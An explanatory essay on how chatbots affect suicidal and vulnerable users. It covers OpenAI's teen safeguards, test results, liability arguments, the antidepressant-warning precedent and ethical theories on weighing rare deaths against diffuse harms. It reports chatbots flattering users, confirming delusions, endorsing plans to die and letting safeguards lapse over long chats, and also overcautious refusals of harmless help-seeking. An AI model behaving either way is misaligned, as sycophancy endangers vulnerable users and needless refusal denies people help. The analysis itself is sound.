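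Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers even when their parents do nothing. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) says that users whom OpenAI's system places in ChatGPT for Teens, its more protective version, cannot switch off the protections, but she gives no error rate for the system. It can mistakenly leave children with the adult version or restrict adults, who may then have to prove their age. O'Leary also defends giving teenagers ChatGPT's memory feature, arguing that it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns, though the Raine and Soelberg cases suggest that it can also reinforce them.

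OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was looking at ways to let adults reach emergency contacts and, in severe cases, at having ChatGPT contact someone the user had chosen. A friend is a gentler first contact than the police, and may know whether the user is writing fiction. But the user has to choose someone before the crisis and still trust them when it comes, and Stein-Erik Soelberg might once have chosen his mother, whom he later killed.

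In September 2025 OpenAI also began switching sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The company says these models apply safety rules more consistently. Switching could help with the failures in long conversations, because a different model would process the history before answering. It could also feel like abandonment to someone attached to the first model's manner, and some users complained when ChatGPT switched them away from GPT-4o without asking.

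The best published results come from OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations. In an automatically graded test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer unwanted answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. These are large improvements by the company's own standards, but OpenAI has not published any measure of whether fewer users came to harm. It also has not separated the effect of switching models from the effect of retraining them.

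### Older and newer tests

In an older test, the models handled questions about suicide inconsistently. In October 2024 Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues put 30 such questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each, and checked whether the answers were direct. ChatGPT directly answered 78 per cent of the questions that clinicians considered high-risk and 73 per cent of the low-risk ones, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. No model directly answered the most dangerous questions. But ChatGPT often avoided harmless questions about where to find help, and Gemini tended to avoid any question about suicide.

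Those models are now obsolete, and single questions miss what happens over weeks of use. Two tests from late 2025 found that better models had not solved the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm and related subjects to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and judged 53 per cent of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43 per cent of GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the group had tested the developer version, without ChatGPT's extra protections, and had done so before the October update. Both sets of results can therefore be right, and a test should cover the product people use as well as the model inside it.

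The child safety group Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where possible. They found that the chatbots usually responded well to a single explicit mention of suicide but missed warning signs scattered through longer conversations. This matches what OpenAI admitted in August 2025. The companies have replaced these models too, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to the chatbots of late 2026.

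### Whether liability makes chatbots less helpful

A company that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot say less. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* makes this argument, drawing on an article by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. Since nobody can predict which conversations will precede a death, a company reduces its legal risk most by having the chatbot give a crisis line's number or end the conversation at any hint of distress. A user who already knows the number may feel ashamed or dismissed, and may turn to a service with fewer protections. Techdirt therefore supports legal protection for companies that try to help, modelled on Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

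A made-up example shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose that out of 10,000 suicidal users, ten will die if a chatbot gives them only a hotline number. If it keeps talking to them, it prevents four of those deaths but contributes to two others, so eight people die. The second policy is better, but it exposes the company to two strong lawsuits instead of none. The four people saved would have no reason to go to court, and may not know that the chatbot made a difference.

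But California's SB 243 is narrower than Techdirt claims. It lets people sue over injuries that result from a violation, so a company that follows its rules is not liable under it, though ordinary negligence claims remain. Techdirt overstates this by describing the law as making a company liable whenever someone later links a conversation to harm. The comparison with Section 230 is also weak, because Section 230 protects websites from liability for other people's words, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model.

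Liability can also encourage companies to improve their chatbots' replies. Abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager may be negligent too. Under California's risk-benefit test, a company could defend a chatbot that keeps talking by showing that it saves more people than it harms, which gives the company a reason to collect the evidence. But a family can easily quote a terrible reply, and will rarely be able to show that a refusal drove someone to despair. SB 1119 partly avoids this problem by prohibiting specific behaviour, such as discouraging a child from telling an adult, whether or not anyone dies.

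The companies' conduct supports both sides. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after families sued, the kind of withdrawal Techdirt predicts. OpenAI faced many more suits but kept letting ChatGPT talk to people in distress, and trained it to reply better. Chatbots were already giving evasive answers in the 2024 test, a year before California passed its first law, so legislation did not cause the evasiveness, although fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may have.

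Medicine has longer experience of how liability changes behaviour. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that when American states limited malpractice liability, hospitals spent 5 to 9 per cent less on elderly heart patients, with no substantial difference in deaths. This suggests that doctors had been ordering some tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves. But costly malpractice claims also helped persuade Harvard's hospitals, in the mid-1980s, to adopt common standards for monitoring patients under anaesthetic, which later spread widely. The standards gave doctors specific steps that protected both patients and themselves. Chatbot companies have no equivalent, but a legislature could create one by limiting liability only for companies that pass independent tests that count useless refusals as failures along with dangerous answers.

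### The antidepressant warning of 2004

Regulators have faced a similar choice before. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered that all antidepressant labels carry its strongest warning, a black box stating that the drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers.

The evidence on antidepressants was better than any that exists for chatbots. FDA staff pooled 24 randomised, placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 per cent of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. In a larger analysis in 2007, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues found a smaller difference, of less than one percentage point. They also found that 61 per cent of depressed young patients improved on the drugs, compared with 50 per cent on a placebo.

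The FDA wanted its antidepressant warnings to make doctors watch young patients more closely, but many doctors prescribed less instead. In a 2014 study of 11 American health plans, Christine Lu and colleagues found that antidepressant use among adolescents in the second year after the warnings was 31 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend. Other researchers found no increase in follow-up visits for those who did start treatment. The warnings therefore seem to have reduced treatment without increasing the monitoring that was supposed to make it safer.

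Researchers still dispute whether the FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants led to more suicides. Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that suicides among young Americans had risen 14 per cent between 2003 and 2004 as prescribing fell. Critics answered that the boxed warning came only in October 2004 and that most of the fall in prescribing came in 2005, when youth suicides did not rise further. The FDA had issued earlier advisories in October 2003 and March 2004, which could support Gibbons's case, but prescribing had barely changed by then.

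Lu's team found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose about 22 per cent among adolescents, which they took as a sign of more suicide attempts, but they found no change in suicide deaths. Critics called poisonings a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many are not attempts and most attempts do not involve these drugs. In 2020 Lu and colleagues used national records to estimate almost 6,000 additional deaths among people aged 10 to 24 between 2005 and 2010. They assumed that without the warnings, suicide rates would have kept falling as they had before. Suicide was also rising among middle-aged Americans, whom the warnings did not cover, so something else may have been pushing rates up.

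The best evidence against the claim that the warnings led to more deaths comes from Britain. In 2003 its regulator advised against giving most of the newer antidepressants to under-18s, and prescribing to that age group fell by about half. Benedict Wheeler and colleagues found no sign of a rise in suicides or in hospital admissions for self-harm. But suicide is so rare at that age that a modest rise could have gone unnoticed.

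In 2007 the FDA extended its warning on antidepressants to people up to 24, but added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide. A warning about chatbots could similarly tell parents what to watch for and whom to call, so that they don't simply take the chatbot away. Sewell Setzer's parents had taken his phone five days before he died.

The new state laws offer a chance to measure such effects early. New York's restrictions start six months before most of California's, so researchers could compare teenagers' hospital visits for self-harm in the two states over that period, and compare both with states that have no such law. The comparison will work only if companies don't apply the same rules everywhere, but OpenAI already offers ChatGPT for Teens outside both states.

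## Ways to weigh rare severe harms against diffuse ones

A company with a limited number of engineers may have to choose between preventing a few deaths and sparing millions of users a small loss. A natural way to start is to estimate the size of each harm. Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, according to Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?* Multiplying both by the number of people exposed gives the expected harm:

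expected harm = people exposed × probability of harm to each × severity

### Adding up the expected harm

Comparing deaths with smaller losses requires a common unit. Health economists often use the healthy year, or one year of life in full health. Someone whose life is a tenth worse for a year loses 0.1 of a healthy year.

In an invented example, a chatbot contributes to 100 deaths a year. Each of these people would otherwise have lived another 40 years, so the deaths take away 4,000 years of life. In the same year, 1 per cent of the chatbot's 800 million users each lose 0.001 of a healthy year, or about nine hours. Across those 8 million people, the loss is 8,000 years, twice the loss from the deaths.

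The answer changes completely with the loss per user:

| Loss to each of 8 million users | Total loss | Compared with the 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 of a year (53 minutes) | 800 years | A fifth as large |
| 0.0005 of a year (4.4 hours) | 4,000 years | Equal |
| 0.001 of a year (9 hours) | 8,000 years | Twice as large |
| 0.01 of a year (3.7 days) | 80,000 years | 20 times as large |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of about 3 per cent of the scale's range. If social satisfaction makes up a tenth of well-being, which is a guess, people with the sycophantic chatbot lost about 0.3 per cent of their well-being. The same loss to 8 million users would total about 1,500 years of well-being over three weeks, or about 25,000 over a year. The experiment did not measure how long the effect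 lasted, so the total could be far below or far above the loss from the deaths.

The number of deaths is uncertain too. The 1 per cent rise in suicides considered earlier would mean 28,800 years lost instead of 4,000. Death records at least rule out a very large effect, but the loss per user could be ten times higher or lower without anyone noticing. A full calculation would also subtract the deaths that chatbots prevent and the small benefits they bring.

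People also disagree about what to count. Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to count psychological harm even when it doesn't lead to physical injury. They would leave out systemic harms, such as damage to democratic institutions, because current safety methods cannot handle them. Their approach would count loneliness but exclude a society's declining ability to settle disagreements, even if that turned out to be the largest harm.

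### Many users at low risk and a few at high risk

A total also doesn't show whom to protect. In the 1980s the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but accounted for half of the cases because they had so many of the babies. Mothers aged 40 or over had a risk of at least 13 per 1,000 but accounted for only 13 per cent of the cases.

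The same could be true of chatbots. Suppose a chatbot adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of suicide for 1.2 million users who show signs of planning it, and a 1-in-2-million risk for the other 799 million. It would contribute to 120 deaths in the small group and about 400 in the large one, so even a perfect safeguard for the small group would prevent less than a quarter of the deaths. But if the risk to ordinary users were 1 in 20 million, the chatbot would contribute to only about 40 deaths among them, and the company should concentrate on the small group.

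Rose distinguished between finding and protecting vulnerable people, which he called a high-risk strategy, and lowering the risk for everyone, which he called a population strategy. OpenAI uses a high-risk strategy when it moves teenagers to ChatGPT for Teens or switches sensitive conversations to a different model. Making the model less sycophantic for all users would be a population strategy.

The high-risk strategy spares most users safeguards they don't need, but the company has to find the people at risk, and even suicide researchers are bad at this. A population strategy protects people whom nobody has identified.

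The weakness of a population-wide measure is that it does very little for each person, which Rose called the prevention paradox, so a rare side effect can cancel the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose was therefore more willing to presume safety when removing an unusual exposure, such as smoking, than when adding a new drug. By this reasoning, a company needs less evidence to remove flattery from its model than to add crisis messages to everyone's conversations.

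*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes the conflict as one between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. In the example with 400 and 120 deaths, a change for everyone could save more people, but a user planning suicide faces 200 times the risk of an ordinary user. Arithmetic cannot determine how much extra weight, if any, that user should get.

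### Whether small losses add up

The expected-harm calculation treats nine hours lost by each of 8 million people as equal to 40 years lost by each of 200 people. Adding up harms to different people to compare totals is called aggregation, and philosophers disagree about when it makes sense.

John Taurek rejected adding up different people's suffering in *Should the numbers count?* (1977). He imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each (Lawlor, 2006, *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*). Taurek said he would flip a coin, which gives all six the same chance. He argued that many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".

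On this view, nobody suffers the 8,000-year loss in the example, because each person loses at most nine hours. The same reasoning implies that 100 deaths are no worse than one, because each person who dies loses only one life. If a company could prevent either 100 deaths or the death of one other person, Taurek would again flip a coin. This is very hard to accept. If the 101 people had to choose a policy before learning which group they were in, saving the larger group would give each a 99 per cent chance of survival, compared with 50 per cent for the coin flip.

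T. M. Scanlon tried to avoid this result in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In a passage quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), Scanlon imagines a man named Jones trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. The station can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought it should rescue him immediately, however many people were watching. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

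Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to every person it affects, and that people can object only on their own behalf. Each viewer can complain about missing 15 minutes of football, but the viewers cannot combine their complaints to outweigh Jones's. Numbers matter only as a tie-breaker when the strongest complaints on both sides are equal (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*), so Scanlon can prefer saving 100 people to saving one. On this view, the company in the chatbot example should prevent the deaths, even if there were only one death and all 800 million users each lost nine hours.

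But ordinary life is full of small risks of death. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) argues that if contractualists applied such principles to everyday risky conduct, they would have to forbid all action. Someone will eventually die on almost any road, and that person's complaint is stronger than any driver's complaint about a longer journey without the road. The same is probably true of any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Scanlon himself later wrote that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory" (Zhang, 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

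In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues the opposite, that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Enough mild headaches, he says, are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through graver injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If each step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then some huge number of headaches is worse than a death.

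Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in the argument or deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Rejecting the last step, for example, means believing that one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone else in the universe. Dorsey (2009) nevertheless argues that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life.

Norcross (1998) argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that five million day-long headaches are worse than one death. Most people would rather take a one-in-a-million risk of dying than have a headache for a day. But if five million people each took that risk, about five of them would die, which is worse than one death.

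The same method works for the chatbot example. A 1-in-40,000 risk of losing 40 years of life is an average loss of nine hours. If 8 million people each took that risk, about 200 would die. On Norcross's view, the diffuse harm is worse than the 100 deaths if the nine-hour figure is right.

Norcross's view uncomfortably implies that killing an innocent person could be permissible if it cured enough headaches. He replies that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year but make journeys slower, and few people think the government is obliged to introduce one.

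In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve set out a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which allows only some claims to be added together. Someone applying the rule finds the person with the most at stake, ignores competing claims that are far weaker, and adds up the rest. Mann (2026) describes this kind of view as a middle ground.

Under the test Voorhoeve (2015) gives in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, a harm counts against a stranger's death if a person could permissibly save themselves from that harm instead of saving the stranger. Because a person may save themselves from paraplegia but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 64 per cent gave both of these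 answers. Another 31 per cent thought that no number of either harm could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is far from representative.

A loss of nine hours would not count against a death under this rule, so the company should prevent the deaths. But nine hours is an average. The same 8,000 years could consist of four lost years for each of 2,000 people, perhaps because they gave up a career or stayed in a destructive relationship on a chatbot's advice. Those losses might be grave enough to count. To apply the rule, a company would need to know how the harm is distributed as well as its total.

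The rule's main difficulty is that adding an option can change which of the others is right, even if nobody chooses the new one. In an example Voorhoeve discusses, 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh the paraplegia, but a severed finger is too small a harm to count against a death. If a rescuer must choose between preventing the paraplegia and preventing the severed fingers, she should save the fingers. If a third option is to save one person from death, the fingers no longer count, and she should prevent the paraplegia.

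Voorhoeve replies that promises can work in the same way. You may normally leave your spare room empty, but not if you have promised it to a friend. You might then be justified in offering it to an asylum seeker instead, so the promise would have changed your choice even though you didn't keep it. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's defence fails, while Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the general approach against similar complaints about its consistency. Under this approach, a company could reverse its ranking of two safety projects because an engineer suggests a third, which the company then rejects.

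### Before and after anyone knows the victims

In the example, 100 deaths among 800 million users amount to a 1-in-8-million risk of death for each user. Though tiny, this risk differs from the small harms that Scanlon or Voorhoeve could ignore, because about 100 people die from it, whereas nobody loses more than nine hours when 8 million people lose nine hours each. Rüger makes a similar point about miners, arguing that combining risks is different from combining headaches because one person can end up suffering the whole harm.

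Contractualists therefore have to decide whether to compare people's complaints before anyone knows who the victims are, which philosophers call ex ante, or afterwards, which they call ex post. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging beforehand. In one of his examples, which Rüger describes, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

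- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
- The third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 children whose names are known.

If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child on average. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick it. Frick argues that it is therefore justifiable to every child, although about 1,000 will die. If the 1,000 children a vaccine will fail are known in advance, he argues that using it is not justifiable to them, and he prefers the vaccine that paralyses a leg. Someone who judges by the outcome would choose the paralysing vaccine in both cases, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

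The two approaches also give different answers in the chatbot example. Before any harm occurs, each user's expected loss from the deaths is 2.6 minutes (a 1-in-8-million risk of losing 40 years). Their expected loss from the diffuse harm is 5.3 minutes (a 1 per cent chance of losing nine hours). Every user who knows nothing about their own risk should therefore want the company to reduce the diffuse harm first. This matches the original calculation without adding up different people's losses. After the harm has occurred, someone has lost 40 years and nobody else has lost more than nine hours, so the deaths matter more.

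Real users don't all face the same risk, however. Adam Raine had told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts, so his risk was far higher than 1 in 8 million, and OpenAI could not have told him that it was a small risk worth taking. Users who reveal that they are in danger are more like the 1,000 named children, and under Frick's approach they have a much stronger claim to protection than the average user.

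Rüger objects that this approach depends too much on what the decision-maker knows. He imagines that doctors have tested the million children and identified the 1,000 whom a vaccine cannot help, but a computer failure erases the names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 1-in-1,000 risk, so the vaccine becomes acceptable, even though the same children will die. By this logic, a chatbot company could make its conduct more acceptable by deleting the scores that show which users are in danger.

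Frick partly answers this with a case in which doctors could identify the children only at great expense. He defends going ahead because there are justifiable limits on what people must spend to find out. A company whose software already scores messages for danger can't easily make that argument.

His approach can also give too much priority to one known person. In one example, a miner named Jones is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a claim. But Rüger reports that Frick thinks this goes too far if there are 1,000 other miners and the safety work would save 20 lives on average. In that case, he would also consider the total loss of life. A company faces a similar choice between hiring staff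 to help users already in crisis and improving its model so that fewer people reach one. Frick's concession suggests that the company should give some priority to users already in crisis, but also consider how many lives each option would save.

### Children, bystanders and carelessness

Children have more to lose than adults, which is a stronger reason to protect them from both rare deaths and diffuse harm than to put deaths first. A 16-year-old who dies might lose more than 60 years of life, compared with 40 for an adult, so 100 such deaths would mean over 6,000 years lost. Children are also less able to judge a risk, and their parents may not know they are taking one. These reasons apply to diffuse harm too, since a child who never learns to settle a quarrel may suffer for decades.

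Risks to third parties would be much harder to justify as a good bet. Suzanne Adams did not agree to any risk from ChatGPT, and she gained nothing from her son's conversations with it. This seems a sound reason to give deaths like hers extra weight, but it cannot justify giving them absolute priority. Norcross points out that higher speed limits also kill children, pedestrians and people who never go near a car but breathe polluted air. Anyone who thinks bystanders' lives must always come first would have to oppose those limits too. Diffuse harm also reaches bystanders, such as the relatives of a man whose chatbot keeps telling him he is right.

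Negligence matters most after the harm has happened. A company that ignores a clear warning has wronged the victims as well as harmed them, so it owes them more than an apology. Negligence is a weaker guide to which harms the company should prevent next, because an accidental death is as bad for the person who dies as a negligent one. Companies can also cause diffuse harm carelessly. OpenAI released its April 2025 update without a specific test for sycophancy, which was a mistake whether or not it led to any deaths.

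### The cost of prevention

A company should sometimes tackle the smaller harm first, because the larger one may be harder to reduce. Suppose it could prevent half of the 100 deaths for $10 million, saving 2,000 years, or cut the diffuse harm by a tenth for $1 million, saving 800 years. Cutting the diffuse harm would save four times as many years per dollar. But if an engineer found a way to prevent the same 50 deaths for $100,000, that would save 25 times as many years per dollar as cutting the diffuse harm, and the company should do it first.

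A large company could usually afford both to prevent rare deaths and to reduce small harms to many users. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. If a life is worth $10 million, which is somewhat less than American agencies now assume, then preventing 50 deaths is worth $500 million. At the same rate, a healthy year is worth $250,000, and preventing the loss of 800 of them is worth $200 million. Both projects would easily pass Hand's test, so the company could not use one as an excuse to neglect the other.

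Safeguards are often harder to justify when the burden falls on users. A safety notice that wasted one minute of each user's time once a year would waste about 1,500 years in total across 800 million users. If a wasted minute counts the same as a minute of life lost, the notice would have to prevent 38 deaths a year to be worthwhile. On Scanlon's view or Voorhoeve's, the wasted minutes would not count against a life at all, so preventing a single death would be enough. But a safeguard that ends conversations may deprive some users of help that keeps them alive, and that harm counts on every view.

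### Fixes that reduce both kinds of harm

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm, so they don't require a choice between them. Voorhoeve notes that a health service may be right to treat colds even if no number of ordinary colds could outweigh a death, because an untreated cold occasionally leads to a life-threatening lung infection. Reducing sycophancy in chatbots may also prevent both small harms and deaths, because the tendency that makes a chatbot take one side in a family quarrel can also lead it to confirm a delusion or endorse a plan to die.

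Slightly reducing every user's exposure to a harm can greatly reduce the number of extreme cases. Suppose that the amount of harmful agreement users receive follows a bell curve, and that only those more than four standard deviations above the average are in serious danger. Among 800 million users, that is about 25,000 people. If the company lowered everyone's exposure by a quarter of a standard deviation, few users would notice, but the number in serious danger would fall by two-thirds, to about 8,600.

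Training a chatbot to disagree with users more often protects those in most danger only if the change also reaches the extreme cases. If the model disagreed more in short chats but still gave in after weeks of conversation, the average would improve and those users would be no safer. A company would therefore have to test long conversations with users who seem deluded or suicidal, as well as ordinary requests for advice.

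Scanlon, Norcross and Voorhoeve disagree about aggregation, but all three would have reason to support a fix that reduces both harms and has little downside. ChatGPT's memory is a harder case, because it can carry both delusions and warnings of danger into later chats, and removing it would take a useful feature from hundreds of millions of people. Most of the benefit might remain if ChatGPT still remembered ordinary facts and warnings of danger but did not treat a user's suspicions as established, though nobody has shown how reliably a model can tell these apart.

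## Whether attention to dramatic cases distorts priorities

A small number of deaths have shaped most of the public discussion of harm from chatbots, and one California law is named after Adam Raine. Critics from several camps think this attention is misplaced, but they disagree about which issues it draws attention away from.

### Who objects to the attention

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* compares the reaction to Sewell Setzer's death with earlier moral panics, meaning public alarm far out of proportion to a threat. Families had blamed suicides on the heavy metal band Judas Priest, the online game EverQuest and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Lawsuits making such claims generally failed because the law protected the works as free speech and the families could not prove causation.

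Freethink's best evidence is a line quoted in many news reports that was badly misleading on its own. The reports quoted a chatbot telling Setzer, "That's not a good reason to not go through with it", but the same reply also included "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!"

The comparison with earlier panics is less convincing, because a song is the same for every listener, while the chatbot replied to what Setzer had told it. Freethink also treats the question of whether *13 Reasons Why* increased suicides as settled, but researchers disagree. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues found that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were about 29 per cent higher than expected in the month after the series was released. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data and thought the rise was hard to attribute to the series.

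The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* adds that some political actors use child safety as an entry point for a wider fight against AI. That may be true, but their motives are not evidence of whether chatbots are dangerous.

Other critics think the headlines focus on the wrong psychological harms. The Hemingway Report, a mental health newsletter, describes two hypothetical users whose cases would not make the news. Sarah tells ChatGPT that she sometimes thinks about hurting herself. ChatGPT stops the conversation and shows her a crisis line number. She closes the app without calling, and the company records a success. Her neighbour Marcus has spent five months talking to a companion chatbot that seems more interested in him than his friends are.

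Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* criticises coverage for also leaving out people whom chatbots help. It cites a study in which one in eight young people had used chatbots for mental health support, and over 90 per cent of those users found them helpful. Readers who see only the lawsuits would not learn this, although users' reports that a chatbot helped are much weaker evidence of benefit than actual improvement in their mental health.

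The remaining critics worry about the balance between present harms and possible catastrophes. Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, fears that narrow measures such as age checks will use up the political attention needed for rules on the most advanced AI. *Nature* made nearly the opposite complaint in a 2023 editorial, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes and criticises the editorial.

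### What psychologists have found

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, they played people lists of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether their list had more men or women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

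In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed about 15 times as many. News coverage was one suspected reason. But when Thorsten Pachur and colleagues compared several explanations of such judgements in 2012, the number of cases people could recall among their own acquaintances explained them best. People can draw on such cases when they judge the risk of cancer, but hardly anyone knows a person whose death involved a chatbot, so their judgements of that risk may depend on the news alone.

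A named victim may also attract more help than a statistic. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this identifiable victim effect in 2007 by paying people five dollars to complete a survey and then asking them to donate to a children's charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.17. When the researchers explained the effect beforehand, donations for Rokia fell to $1.36, but donations for the millions barely changed, at $1.26. Warning the public that dramatic cases can distort priorities could likewise reduce concern for the person in the headline without increasing concern for anyone else.

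Later studies have found a much smaller effect or none. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains only a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in how much people help. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. People may therefore favour identified victims less than the original experiment suggested.

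In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the "availability cascade", in which alarm about a danger can produce more alarm. People who know little about the danger take other people's concern as evidence that it is serious. Those with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and campaigners and journalists supply new examples. One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside a chemical dump in New York State, where, they argued, people were more alarmed than the evidence of harm to health justified.

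The chatbot lawsuits partly resemble a cascade, because each widely reported case gives other families a reason to search a dead relative's phone and call a lawyer. This can explain why cases appear so quickly. But they would also appear quickly if chatbots were truly dangerous and families were only now recognising it, so the pace of new cases doesn't show whether the alarm is justified.

Misplaced fear can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next year, around six times the number of victims aboard the hijacked planes. In 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues questioned this explanation. They found that fatal crashes had risen mainly in the north-east, near the attacks, and thought stress and impaired driving explained the rise better than extra driving.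 After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more.

The effect of public alarm about chatbots also depends on what people do instead of using them. A teenager who stops confiding in ChatGPT may be safer if they talk to an aunt, but perhaps not if they tell nobody. Doctors' reaction to the antidepressant warnings raised the same concern.

### When one case reveals a wider fault

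Slovic, one of the researchers behind the Rokia experiment, also gave a good reason to pay attention to rare accidents. In 1987 he argued that an accident matters partly because of what it reveals about future risk. A train crash that kills many people may reveal little, because engineers already understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but suggested experts did not fully understand their own reactors.

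A chatbot death can signal a wider fault because millions of people use the same model. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Even if ChatGPT did not contribute to his death, that fault mattered to every user who might confide in it for weeks. One conversation is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, but not to estimate how often it does.

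Doctors have long relied on reports of a few striking cases to spot possible harms. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote a letter to *The Lancet* about malformed babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He was right, and the drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. But in 1998 the same journal published a report by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, much larger studies found no link, and the journal eventually retracted the report. Both reports justified a quick investigation, but only McBride's justified avoiding the product.

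Lawsuits can also expose faults that experts missed. In his Hyperdimensional essay *For All Issues So Triable*, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that the European Union's AI Act and several prominent American AI bills did not mention sycophancy. He writes that researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help build a biological weapon than for deciding how it should answer a troubled teenager. He admits that his own writing had the same gap.

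A court can also make a company hand over documents that it would never give to a survey researcher. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry in the 1990s produced millions of pages of internal records. The order to release most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats on 8 December is a smaller example. But this depends on how far a case gets, and the Setzer case settled before either side had finished collecting evidence.

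Some people see these deaths as a warning about much more powerful systems. *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports that Nate Soares, co-author of a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks the Raine case shows fundamental problems with controlling the technology. The case supports part of his argument, since OpenAI's own rules prohibited many of the replies Adam received. It is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would escape human control altogether.

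### Whether one concern crowds out another

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested *Nature*'s complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read none. All then rated catastrophic risks and present ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

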